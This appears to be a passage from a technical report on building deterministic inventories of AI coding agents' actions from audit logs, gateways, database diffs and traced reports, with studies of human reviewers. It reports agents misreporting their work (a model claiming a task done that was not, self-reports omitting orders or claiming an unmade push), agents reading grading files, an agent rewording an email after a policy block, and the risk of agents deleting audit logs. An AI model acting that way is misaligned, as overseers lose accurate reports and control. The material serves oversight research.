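Providers also run some tools themselves, such as web search and code execution. Houlamy and colleagues note that traffic from these tools starts at the provider and never passes through the sandbox's proxy. SplitBench turns these tools off by default. When they are on, the proxy can record the model request that enabled a search and any results in the reply, but not the connections the provider made to run the search.

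## Audit logs of outside services

The network record of the supplier order contains requests and replies, so counting the actual orders requires the supplier's own data. Many services keep an audit log of the requests they receive, who made them and what they affected. The log can record effects that no collector on the developer's machine could observe. But it often leaves out reads by default, and it may list the developer as the requester even when the agent made the request.

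### What a service-side record adds

Suppose the remote build in the constructed session publishes the preview site from the company's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The build first creates a bucket, which is a container for stored files. CloudTrail, the audit log of AWS, would then contain an event like this invented and shortened one:

```
time        14:16:05
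identity    role site-builder, session build-318
service     S3 (file storage)
action      CreateBucket
parameters  bucketName: shop-preview-318
error       none
request ID  7F2A91C04D
```

The event shows that AWS accepted the request, which identity made it and which object it created. The request came from the build machine, so a tracer or proxy in the agent's sandbox would not have recorded it. The event contains no reference to an agent. To connect the event to the agent, a reader also needs the build system's record of which push started build 318.

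According to AWS, when a request fails, including for lack of permission, its event contains an error code and a message. Some AWS services put the error in the response data instead of in its own field, so a rule that checks only the error field would list some failed requests as effects.

A service's log can also record what a request caused. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives the example of CloudFormation, which sets up a group of resources from a template. One request to create the group leads CloudFormation to make further requests for servers, databases and storage. CloudTrail records these too, with the name of the service that made them, whereas a proxy in the sandbox would record only the original request.

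An inventory program can match the proxy's copy of a reply to the service's audit event by the request ID, which the service generates, returns in the reply and normally includes in the event. If the reply never arrived, the program has to match the action, parameters and time instead. The time in a CloudTrail event is when the request was completed, according to the clock of the AWS machine that handled it, so the program has to allow for some difference from the sandbox's clock.

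### What AWS and Google Cloud record by default

CloudTrail separates management events from data events. Management events are mostly changes to resources, such as creating a bucket or altering permissions. Data events are operations on or within a resource, such as reading or writing a stored file, or running a function.

Every AWS account has a free event history that holds the last 90 days of management events but no data events. To log data events, the customer has to set up a trail, which delivers events to storage the customer chooses, and specify which resources to cover. New trails don't log data events by default. AWS charges extra for them and notes that their volume is often high.

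In the example, the event history would include the creation of the bucket but not the upload of the site's pages. If a program had read a customer's file from another bucket, the event history wouldn't include that either.

Google Cloud, Google's competing service, makes a similar division. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* lists four kinds of log:

- Admin Activity logs, which Google always writes;
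- System Event logs, which it also always writes;
- Policy Denied logs, which customers can exclude from storage;
- Data Access logs, which are off by default except for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that Admin Activity logs cover changes to the configuration or metadata of resources, such as creating a virtual machine or changing someone's permissions. Customers can't disable them.

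| | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud audit logs |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Management events | Admin Activity, System Event and Policy Denied logs |
| Must be switched on | Data events, and records of calls made through private network endpoints | Data Access logs, except for BigQuery |
| Retention | 90 days in the event history; indefinitely in a trail's storage unless the customer sets a limit | 400 days for Admin Activity and System Event logs |
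| Size limit | 100 KB for the request's parameters and 100 KB for the response | 256 KiB per log entry |

According to Google Cloud, the 400 days are fixed, and customers can't delete or reconfigure the store that holds these logs. The same store holds logs of administrators' actions in Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail. Those logs wouldn't contain an ordinary email such as the one that accepted the annual plan. Google Cloud charges for keeping logs in other stores for more than 30 days.

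CloudTrail keeps a request's parameters, but if they exceed 100 KB it omits them instead of shortening them. It keeps response data only for requests that change something, so an event for a read can identify the file but not the data that came back. If an inventory has to show what an agent learned from a file, it needs a copy of the file as it was when the agent read it, or the proxy's record.

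AWS divides its data centres into geographic regions, and AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* warns that a search covers only one account in one region. If the build creates its bucket in Ireland and the inventory program searches only Frankfurt, the search won't find the bucket's creation. A trail can cover all the regions enabled in the account, and AWS recommends this setup.

### Late, repeated and missing entries

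A local trace is ready as soon as the session ends, but a cloud log usually isn't. CloudTrail delivers events about five minutes after the request on average, and AWS doesn't guarantee this time. If the inventory program reads the log two minutes after the agent's last request, it will probably miss that request.

There is no guaranteed maximum delay before an event appears in a log, so waiting ten minutes or an hour makes a complete log more likely but never certain. The inventory should include the time the program read each log. The program should also save the events it used, because a second run the next day may give a longer list as more events arrive, and nobody could reproduce the first list without the saved events.

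AWS designed CloudTrail to deliver each event at least once, so a trail's files sometimes contain duplicates. Duplicates have the same event ID, so a program can count events correctly by removing repeated IDs. When a retried request creates two orders, the service has handled two requests, and each has its own event. Removing events merely because they look alike would hide the second order.

CloudTrail sometimes adds to its record later. A late or corrected event may include an addendum that gives the reason for the delay or supplies a field that was missing or wrong. An event can be late because a service had an outage and couldn't log to CloudTrail, which AWS calls "exceptionally rare". Until the event arrives, the log looks the same as if nobody had made the request. If the customer's own storage is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the log files for 30 days.

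An empty search result can mean that nothing happened, that the log excludes that kind of event, that the inventory program searched the wrong region, or that the event has not reached the log yet. The program can rule out some of these explanations if it saves the logging configuration along with the events. It can then print "no deletions of stored files recorded; data events were off", which gives the reader a reason to check the storage bucket.

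The agent should also be unable to change or delete the log. The CloudTrail event history can't be altered, but an agent with broad permissions might be able to delete a trail's files, which are in ordinary storage. AWS offers trails that an organization's central account controls. The individual accounts can see that such a trail exists but can't change or delete it, and by default they can't read its files. This protects the record from an agent that runs with a developer's permissions, but the developer may have to ask a colleague for the events.

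### When the agent looks like the developer

A service can record only the identity that comes with a request. In the constructed session, the agent probably pushed the branch with the developer's key and sent the email from the developer's mailbox. The order may be even harder to attribute, because if the web shop and the agent use the same company key for the supplier's API, the supplier's log can't be used to tell the agent's orders from the shop's.

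In guidance on agents from April 2026, AWS warns that developers often let coding agents use the developer's own administrator credentials, shared roles or even roles meant for live systems. A role is an identity with set permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. CloudTrail then records the agent's requests under the developer's name. The network address and client program may not show which of them made a request either, since both people and agents run the AWS command-line tool, often on the same laptop.

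An inventory program could select everything the developer's account did between the start and end of the session. That would work if the developer was away, but if the developer was deleting old files at the time, the inventory would attribute those deletions to the agent. The typo fix in the comparison of local files raises the same problem, but here there is no process tree to separate the developer's actions from the agent's.

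An audit log can omit where an action originated when one agent passes work to another. Nian and colleagues describe a case where agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party extension to call an outside API. If the log contains only B's call, a reader can identify the immediate caller but not the agent that started the task or the extension that B selected. A complete account would need the whole chain from the user to the service.

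### Separate identities and session names

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own identity. AWS recommends creating roles just for agents, with narrower permissions than a person would have, and tagging them, for example with "Usage: Agent". An administrator can then list all agent roles, and anyone reading the logs can tell an agent's requests from a person's.

In the AWS examples, the developer names the agent role in the settings of a tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent. That setting covers requests made through the server, but a command the agent runs in the shell uses whatever credentials are available there, which may still be the developer's. For the log to be reliable, the agent's whole environment should contain only the agent's credentials.

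A role that many agents share doesn't identify a particular session, so the inventory also needs a correlation identifier, a value that appears in every record of the same piece of work. On AWS, the name given to a set of temporary credentials can serve as one:

1. When session 8c41 starts, the harness requests temporary credentials for the agent role under the name `agent-8c41`.
2. CloudTrail records this request, along with any tags that the harness attached, such as one that marks the user as an AI.
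3. Every later request with these credentials has `agent-8c41` in its identity field.
4. The inventory program selects the events with that name.

The sample code from AWS uses a fixed name, `agent-data-reader`, which would make two simultaneous sessions look like one. To separate them, a harness has to generate a new name for each session. The program that requests the credentials also chooses the name and tags, so, as AWS points out, anyone who relies on them must trust that nobody has modified that program.

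AWS runs several tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One of them can call over 15,000 AWS operations, according to a March 2026 AWS post. When an agent makes a request through one of these servers, the CloudTrail event contains the developer's role as usual, but AWS also adds a field that names the server and that the caller can't forge.

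An inventory that relies on this marker can miss requests, because AWS classifies the marked requests as data events. These are recorded only if the customer turns on data-event logging, and they don't appear in the free event history. The marker also identifies the server rather than the agent or session, and the server's name replaces the request's original network address.

Events from shell commands have no marker. When an agent deletes a stored file through a managed server, the event is marked. If the agent uses the AWS command-line tool instead, the request goes directly to the storage service with the developer's credentials, and the event looks like the developer's own work. An inventory made only from marked events would omit this second deletion with no sign of a gap. AWS presents this as a limit of the marker's scope and advises customers to restrict the underlying role's permissions,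 which apply however the request is made.

### Gateways that record tool calls

A company can send all of the agent's calls to outside services through a gateway instead of relying on each service to identify the agent. The gateway receives each tool call, checks whether the call is allowed, passes it to the service if so, and returns the reply. Unlike the web proxy, it handles whole tool calls, so it can record the tool's name, the arguments and the session without reconstructing them from web traffic.

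The gateway can also hold the credentials. The agent in the constructed session would then ask the gateway to create an order, and the gateway would add the supplier's key. AWS describes a similar arrangement for tool servers that customers run themselves, where the server exchanges each request's token for a suitable AWS role. The service's log then contains an identity the company chose, and the gateway's log connects that identity to the agent's session.

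If the gateway stores the request ID from each reply, an inventory program can join the gateway's log with the supplier's. For the order, the gateway's entry might contain the session, the tool call, the arguments and the supplier's request ID. The supplier's entry, if the company can get it, would contain the same ID, the order number and the result. The gateway's log can also be used to check the harness's log.

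A gateway can also record calls that never reach the service, which the service's own log cannot. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. The mail service would record only the email it sent. A gateway that handled the check and the approval could record the blocked version too, so a reader could see that the agent had rewritten the message after a refusal.

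Recording calls in this way needn't slow an agent noticeably, since a model usually takes seconds to respond. Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for a component that checks calls before they run and keeps a tamper-evident record.

But a gateway covers only the calls that pass through it. A coding agent generally needs a shell, and a shell with network access and its own credentials can reach the same services without the gateway. AWS suggests removing general-purpose tools from agents that need to reach AWS only through tool servers. The operator of a coding agent would have to keep the shell and instead limit the sandbox's network access and credentials. A gateway's log, like a proxy's, also can't show whether a request that got no response created an order.

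### Services that provide no log

The company in the constructed session can open the audit log of its own AWS account, but the supplier controls access to its own log. A small supplier may keep only technical logs for its staff, or give customers a list of orders without the requests that created them. Even within AWS, CloudTrail covers most services but not all.

If a service's audit log is unavailable, an inventory program can use the data that the service offers to customers. If the supplier's reply included an order number, the program can look up the order and record its status, price and creation time. If there was no reply, it can compare lists of orders fetched before and after the session. A new order in the second list is direct evidence that the order exists, and two new orders would reveal a duplicate.

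This comparison has the same weaknesses as comparing local files. Other people also use the system at the same time, so the new order may have come from a colleague or from the web shop. The comparison also misses changes that don't appear in the list, such as a switch to the annual plan in the account settings. The inventory should therefore record that the order appeared between two times, and attribute it to the agent only if another record, such as the proxy's, connects the agent to the order.

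AWS acknowledges a similar difficulty with a separate service that records resource configurations. If several users change the same resource in quick succession, the service may record only the final configuration, and matching that record with CloudTrail events may not show who made which change.

### Comparing the database of a simulated service

In a test, the operator can give each agent its own copy of the outside service and read the copy's database before and after the session. Nobody else uses that copy, so every difference comes from the agent's session. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this principle, with replicas of Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar, and 224 tasks for agents.

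The paper treats a service as a function

f(r, S) = (S′, O),

where r is a request, S is the state of the service before it, S′ is the state afterwards and O is the reply. An agent can observe only r and O, and the same is true of a proxy. The benchmark also has S and S′, because each replica keeps its state in a database that the test program can read.

The agent works by writing shell commands and scripts. The test environment intercepts all its network traffic and sends it to the replicas, which accept the same requests as the real services and return errors in the same format. The test program copies the database tables before the agent starts and after it finishes, then compares the rows. It classifies objects as created, deleted or updated, much as a file comparison does, but identifies each row by its permanent primary key instead of a path. An object keeps its key when its name changes,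 so this avoids the guesswork about renamed files.

The resulting list is a deterministic inventory of lasting changes. The benchmark then compares it with the changes the task called for. Each expected change is written as a rule that specifies the kind of change, the table, the required values and the number of rows. For the supplier order, a rule could require exactly one new row in the orders table, with a particular product. This rule would catch an accidental duplicate even if the agent had received only one reply.

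A further rule covers changes that nobody asked for. Every difference must match one of the expected changes or involve only fields that the task ignores, such as automatic timestamps. Anything else makes the whole task fail. If A is the set of expected changes for a task, its score is

s = c × (number of changes in A that the agent made),

where c is 1 if there were no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent has to make five changes to a calendar. It makes all five but also deletes an unrelated appointment, and so gets 0 points out of 5. An agent that makes only three of the changes and touches nothing else gets 3.

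One task involves two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, read the other one, and add the tag "Latin_America" if the text mentions Argentina. Comparing databases counts only the deleted file and the new tag, whereas checking for a fixed sequence of calls might penalize an agent that found the files in an unusual way.

Pysklo and colleagues published results for nine models in February 2026. Agents received no documentation for the services and had to learn by trial and error which requests were available. The score is the share of expected changes that earned points, and a task counts as passed only if the agent made every expected change and no others. The table shows the two best and two worst models.

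| Model | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral-2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

All nine models date from 2025 and several are small, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current agents can do. The best model failed about a quarter of the tasks, but the scores combine two kinds of failure that an inventory would list separately, leaving something undone and changing something that should have been left alone. Giving agents the relevant documentation raised the pass rate by an average of 7 percentage points.

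In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files into a hub, a feature that Box had opened to outside programs only in July 2025. Without documentation, the model tried an older feature, received empty replies and claimed to have completed the task. A comparison of the database's contents showed no new hub, so nobody had to interpret the agent's text to tell that the claim was false. With the documentation, the model created the hub and added the files.

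The rules still need human judgement. Pysklo and colleagues had two language models draft the tasks, the starting data and the expected changes, which people then reviewed and edited. An agent that finds a reasonable solution the rules don't allow will fail. For example, one that leaves behind a temporary folder it created would fail even if the user wouldn't mind.

As with local files, comparing two states misses reads, which about 55% of the tasks involve, and changes that the agent later reverses. In the Argentina task, an agent that guessed the tag without opening the file would produce the same result as one that had read it. If an agent posts a message and then deletes it, the final tables may not show the message, although in a real workplace someone could have read it before it was deleted.

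The replicas also reproduce only part of each service. They have to match the real service's answers to the requests that the tasks use, and Pysklo and colleagues test whether they do. The replicas leave out internal side effects such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues argue the agent can't observe and don't matter for scoring. These side effects can matter a great deal for an inventory. For example, adding someone to a calendar event may send that person an email disclosing the title and guest list, but the comparison lists only a changed event.

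## Turning raw records into a report a person can read

The records of the constructed session could contain tens of thousands of events, but the developer will probably read only a page or two, so a program has to select what to include by fixed rules. Wu and colleagues describe such rules for Caper, their system for approving a coding agent's commands. Caper reports on one command at a time for a language model, but the same steps can produce an inventory of a whole session for a human reader.

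### How Caper builds a report

Caper runs each proposed shell command in a container with no network access, using strace to record its system calls. It then compiles a report of the command's effects:

1. It removes background activity. The shell, the library loader and the tracer produce events of their own whatever the command does. Caper records these once, when the container starts, and subtracts them from every later trace.
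2. It keeps lasting file changes, attempts to use the network, and output that the user would see. The file changes come from comparing the workspace before and after the command, and small text files get a short diff.
3. It names the process responsible for each effect. If the effect could carry data, as output and network traffic can, Caper also lists the files that the same process had read beforehand.
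4. It keeps every successful read of a credentials file, even if nothing else follows. If the output seems to contain a secret, the report gives the type of secret but not its value.
5. It merges repeated operations on the same file or address. The report should fit in 4 kibibytes and can never exceed 8. If it is over the target, Caper first groups the files from step 3 by directory, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarizes the file changes.
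6. It prints how many events of each kind it observed, included and omitted, along with whether the command finished. Caper never cuts these lines to save space.

Step 1 subtracts events by count. If an event occurs b times in the background record and t times in the command's trace, max(0, t − b) occurrences remain. For example, if the shell always opens a certain language file twice and the trace contains three such reads, one remains, because the command itself may have made it. But the background record comes from a nearly idle container, so it doesn't include the many library files that Python opens when it starts. Removing those requires a separate list of routine paths.

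Step 3 shows only that a read came before an effect. In the constructed session, the migration script read `migrations/0007.sql` and then wrote to `test.db`, and the link between them is correct. But if a process read 40 files and sent one of them, Caper would list all 40 as possible sources. It would also miss a source if one process read the file and another sent its contents.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval system that uses a broader rule. A new file inherits the recorded origins of every input that went into it, whether or not the agent copied anything from that input. This preserves the connection through a series of intermediate files, but late in a long session it can attach far too many origins to a file.

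Wu and colleagues measured the size of Caper's reports on SABER, a benchmark of software tasks where carrying out a request carelessly does damage. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the median trace, and 95% of reports were no larger than 2.6 KB, so most needed no cuts. But the median session in SWE-chat has 59 actions, and if each had a 0.9 KB report, the developer would have 53 KB to read. A session inventory therefore has to group events across commands as well as within them.

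### Keeping the output identical

A program can give different reports from the same records even without a language model. It might read several logs in parallel and print events in the order they arrive. If two events have the same timestamp, a program without a rule for ties may order them differently each time. Local times and phrases such as "ten minutes ago" also make the text depend on where or when the program runs.

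Sorting prevents most of this. The program can sort events by time, then by collector, then by their position in that collector's record, which leaves no ties. It needs a similar rule for choosing what to leave out, so that if only 20 of 30 equally important files fit, the same 20 appear every time. It should also print the version of its rules and save the settings. Similarly, in their study of self-reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich record the code version and a hash of the configuration in every result file.

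Comparing two runs of the same command takes more work. If the developer restores the old test database and runs `make migrate` again, the kernel assigns new process numbers, the clock has moved on, and temporary files may have new random names. The two reports could differ on almost every line although the effects were identical. The program can replace these values with stable ones:

- It numbers processes by their place in the process tree, so that 4100 and 4101 in the migration trace become 1 and 1.1.
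- It gives times as minutes and seconds from the start of the session, and leaves them out when it compares runs.
- It replaces the random part of a temporary file's name with a placeholder.

Such replacements can hide real differences. A rule that replaced every number in a file name would make `0007.sql` and `0008.sql` look like the same migration. The stored records should keep the original values so that a reader can trace any line of the report back to its event.

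### The finished report for the constructed session

The report below is an invented example that combines the records described so far. It assumes that the collectors covered the harness as well as the commands it ran, that the proxy could read the push and the email, and that the company could list the orders it had placed with the supplier. The source of each entry is in square brackets.

```
SESSION 8c41    length 12:30    rules 1.4    outside logs read at +30:00

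OUTSIDE THE SANDBOX
+08:52  Branch "payments" pushed to git.example/shop      [proxy]
        Reply: accepted
+09:40  Order 5521 created at api.supplier.example        [proxy]
        Requests: 1.  New orders in list: 1 (provisional) [order list]
+11:20  Email to sales@supplier.example                   [proxy]
        Reply: accepted for delivery
        Text: "we will take the annual plan"
+16:05  Storage bucket shop-preview-318 created           [cloud log]
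        By build 318, which the push at +08:52 started    [build log]
        Page uploads: no record (data events off)

SECRETS
+01:30  config/credentials.env read                       [tool log]
        Contents sent to the model provider               [proxy]

FILES
+02:11  Package paykit 4.2.0 from registry.example        [proxy]
        18,446,201 bytes received
        1,312 files created in .venv/                     [files]
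+05:10  /tmp/rename_calls.py created, run, deleted        [system calls]
        Wrote cart.py and models.py
+06:45  test.db changed, 8,192 to 12,288 bytes            [files]
        By "make migrate", exit status 0                  [system calls]
        Read beforehand: migrations/0007.sql
        settings.local.toml created, 640 bytes            [files]
        Ignored by git
        5 source files changed, +142 -97 lines            [files]
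        checkout.py +61 -40   refunds.py +38 -27
        invoices.py +19 -13   cart.py +12 -9   models.py +12 -8

COVERAGE
Events recorded: 48,212.  Lost by the tracer: 0
Behind the lines above: 6,840.  Left out as routine: 41,372
Model requests: 60, with 18.3 MB sent
No collector for: delivery of the email
```

The report is a little under 2 KB. It includes the order, the preview site and the annual plan, all of which the agent left out of its own report. The build created the storage bucket more than three minutes after the agent finished, so a report compiled at the end of the session would have omitted it.

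Effects outside the sandbox come first because the developer can't reverse them by restoring files. Someone had to choose that order, and a security team might prefer to see the secrets first. The report also doesn't flag problems, so the developer has to notice that nobody asked for an annual plan.

### Filter rules as human judgements

People write the rules that the fixed code applies, deciding which paths are routine, which files count as credentials, and how long a diff can be. Wu and colleagues tested one such choice by removing the diffs from Caper's reports. In a set of 102 tasks with hidden damage, the number in which the damage went through rose from 8 to 14. The increase came entirely from tasks in which a tool overwrote a file. Without diffs, a deletion is still obvious in the report, but an overwritten file appears only as a change in file size.

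File sizes can also fail to reveal deleted data. In another of their tasks, the user asks for `make migrate`, and the command also deletes three tables from an SQLite database. Caper's report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model that read the report blocked the command as a possible loss of data. But the command had also run `VACUUM`, which compacts the file. SQLite normally keeps a deleted table's space for later use, so without `VACUUM` the size might not have changed. A rule that counted the rows in each table would be more reliable.

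Rules can also be wrong. SABER identifies harm partly by matching patterns in an agent's commands. Wu and colleagues checked the matches and found that the rules had counted a search for the text `scp` as running `scp`, a program that copies files between machines, and had counted listing scheduled jobs as adding one. They corrected the rules and applied them to every system they had tested, which lowered the measured rates of harm by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points.

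Nobody can correct a language model's omissions this way, because there is no written rule to inspect. Its omissions may also depend on how the session went. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the types of action in 2,327 self-reports with each agent's stated plan and the log of what it did. When agents kept to their plans, the reports tended to match the logs. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Some of this correlation may arise because both measures use the same plans and logs, and the typical report had only four claims to compare. But the result suggests that self-reports are less accurate when an agent departs from its plan, which is when a developer most needs to know what happened.

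In one example, an agent claimed to have pushed its changes. Its log contained file edits and a `git status` command, but no push. An inventory of that session would not have listed a push.

The disadvantage of a fixed rule is that it makes no exceptions. If an agent changed a system library and a later command loaded it, a rule that drops all reads of system libraries would still discard that read.

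### Testing reports on harmful tools and harmless twins

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a report of observed effects leads to better decisions. They built the 102 tasks with hidden damage from 13 small projects in the tests of YoloFS, the filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review. In each task, the agent gets an ordinary request, such as deploying the project, and runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. The tool is a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Every task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, in which the tool does only its proper job, so blocking the command there is always a mistake.

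A language model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, allowed or blocked each command. The researchers varied what the judge could read. In one version, the same model first predicted the command's effects from the command and the files it referred to.

| What the judge read | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
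| The same, with Caper's report of observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With no judge, 71.6% of the harmful tasks ended in harm. A judge without the report prevented most of that harm, but only by blocking many commands, including 63 of the 102 harmless ones. With the report, it blocked just one harmless command. Predictions reduced harm at least as well as observations did, and the gap of four tasks may be chance, since each task ran only once. But predictions couldn't clear a harmless command. The judge blocked every harmless twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read.

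A report also needs a capable reader. With a weaker model as the judge, Caper's report cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have made the weaker judge more likely to approve commands in general.

The researchers gave another group of agents YoloFS's summaries of changes after each command and left them to undo any damage. Of the 102 harmful tasks, 35.3% ended in harm. The agent went back to an earlier state in 66 tasks, and 3 of those ended in harm. It never went back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Caper's harm rate was 6.9% in the same harness, Claude Code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because the researchers counted harm in files that a user would still have had the chance to review.

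No person judged any of these commands. Caper's developers also built the tasks, and every task involves an unexpected change to a local file, which Caper's reports are well suited to reveal. On the more varied tasks in SABER, harm fell from 19.7% with no approval step to 6.7% with Caper, but the share of tasks that agents completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%.

### People reading records of agents' work

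Hossain and colleagues ran a similar test with people. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

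Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

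Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment for differences between scenarios and participants, the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either display. The study's consequence statements were correct, whereas a real program would sometimes miss a consequence or get it wrong.

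Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took slightly more than twice as long per decision as with a short description. People who review dozens of actions a day may not take that time. *HANSEL* (2026), a system for checking the work of web agents, similarly notes that full execution logs contain the most information but can overwhelm ordinary users.

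A clearer layout can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but an inventory taken from the cart itself would have shown the two items it actually contained.

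For the final study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the original.

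The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. The ticks were based on the agent's reasoning, so they also appeared beside requirements the agent wrongly believed it had met. A deterministic inventory doesn't rely on the agent's beliefs, but its designers could cause the same problem by putting a tick beside every command that ended with exit status 0.

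Other studies also suggest that finding information is easier than knowing what to look for. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions chosen for them about agents' sessions, taking an average of 90 seconds with a new interface and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work without being told what was wrong. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely.

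For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who hand long tasks to agents. All 12 had difficulty working out afterwards what the agent had decided and why. The team then built a tool that shows a session as a tree of directions the agent pursued or dropped. In a test with 14 researchers, participants said they understood the agent's decisions better with the tree than with a chat transcript and a list of files. These self-reports don't show whether participants understood the decisions correctly.

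### Visual diffs of a program's structure

A list of changed files doesn't show how the parts of a program fit together. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that maps a program's components and the connections between them. After an agent edits the program, the tool draws a new map and highlights what the agent added, changed or removed. Twelve developers used it for a week on their own projects.

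Several people found problems they might otherwise have missed. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, and saw from a "-1" on the map that something was gone, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a large program into modules, but the new map had no new components. This made the person suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken.

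At the end of the week, 10 of the 12 developers said the maps made them more confident in their understanding of the code, while only 2 said they trusted the agent more. That is a better result than the misplaced confidence in the Magentic-UI study, but Sahni and colleagues didn't check whether the developers' understanding was correct. They also had no comparison group, so ordinary diffs might have helped as much.

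The coding agent draws Rasoi's maps, so they aren't deterministic inventories. The tool gives the agent instructions for describing the program's structure in a data file, and a separate program checks the file and displays it. If the agent leaves a component out of both versions of the map, the comparison can't show a change to it. If the agent describes the same component differently the second time, the map may show a change that never happened. Fixed code could draw a cruder map from the import statements in the source files, which would let a developer compare versions without relying on the agent.

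## How complete an inventory can be inside an instrumented sandbox

The finished report for the constructed session lists all ten effects, but a developer couldn't know that from the report alone, because an inventory missing one would look just as complete. In a sandbox where every route out passes a collector, an inventory can come close to listing everything in scope, but showing that it has done so requires evidence from a source other than the collectors.

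### Measuring completeness

Let T be the set of in-scope effects that really happened, and I the set of effects that the inventory correctly lists. The inventory's completeness is

C = |I| / |T|.

An inventory with nine of the ten effects has a completeness of 0.9. False entries don't change C, so they need a separate count.

The inventory program has access to I but not T. If it uses its own records as the reference, any effect that no collector observed is missing from both sets, so C is 1 however much is missing. The reference therefore has to come from another source. An operator can run a test session that performs a known list of actions, or use a simulated service and read its database afterwards. For a real session, the usual choice is another party's record. Comparing that record with the inventory can reveal omissions but can't rule them out, since both records may lack the same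 effect.

*NovaFabric*, the recorder for agent sessions, has a published completeness score of 0.652, averaged over ten test scenarios. For each scenario, the developer listed three to ten kinds of record that should exist, such as model calls, file changes and human approvals. The score is the share of those kinds that were present, and the lists deliberately include some that NovaFabric can't record yet. Because the score counts kinds of record and not individual events, it doesn't show what share of events was lost or whether the kinds that were present were complete.

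The lists did expose a serious fault in an earlier version, where the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every session. The code that detects these events had never been connected to the code that records them, so the program discarded them without an error message. An inventory made from those sessions would have contained no file changes.

NovaFabric also recorded all 130 model calls and all 430 calls to tool servers that its developer expected from the scenarios. Both counts come from NovaFabric's own records, so an unexpected call that the recorder missed wouldn't have lowered the score. In a stronger check on a different deployment, NovaFabric's record of model calls agreed with the model provider's ledger in all 13 periods compared.

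### Conditions for near-complete coverage

An inventory can be nearly complete if the sandbox meets four conditions:

1. Every route by which the agent can cause an effect passes a collector.
2. The agent can't change or stop the collectors.
3. The collectors lose no events.
4. The operator decides what is in scope before the session starts.

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) aim to meet the first condition for everything inside one machine. They run the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and record the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. They call the evidence "complete" at the virtual machine's boundary, meaning that it includes every program started, file accessed and host contacted, whether the agent acted directly or through a script.

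In one example, an agent had to find invented entries in a bibliography and ran a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of academic publications. The harness logged a single action, while AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to Crossref. AgentSpy also records file reads that a test of the result would miss. In 6 of 88 combinations of task and model where all three runs passed every test, an agent had read the files used to grade it.

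Even this record is complete only for the events that Bühler and colleagues chose to include. To limit the volume, they leave out calls that don't name a file, host or program, which excludes most operations on files that are already open. In the constructed session, their record would show that the migration script opened `test.db` for writing, but not that it wrote 8,192 bytes. A script that opened the database and changed nothing would leave the same record, so the inventory would also need a file comparison to show whether the database changed.

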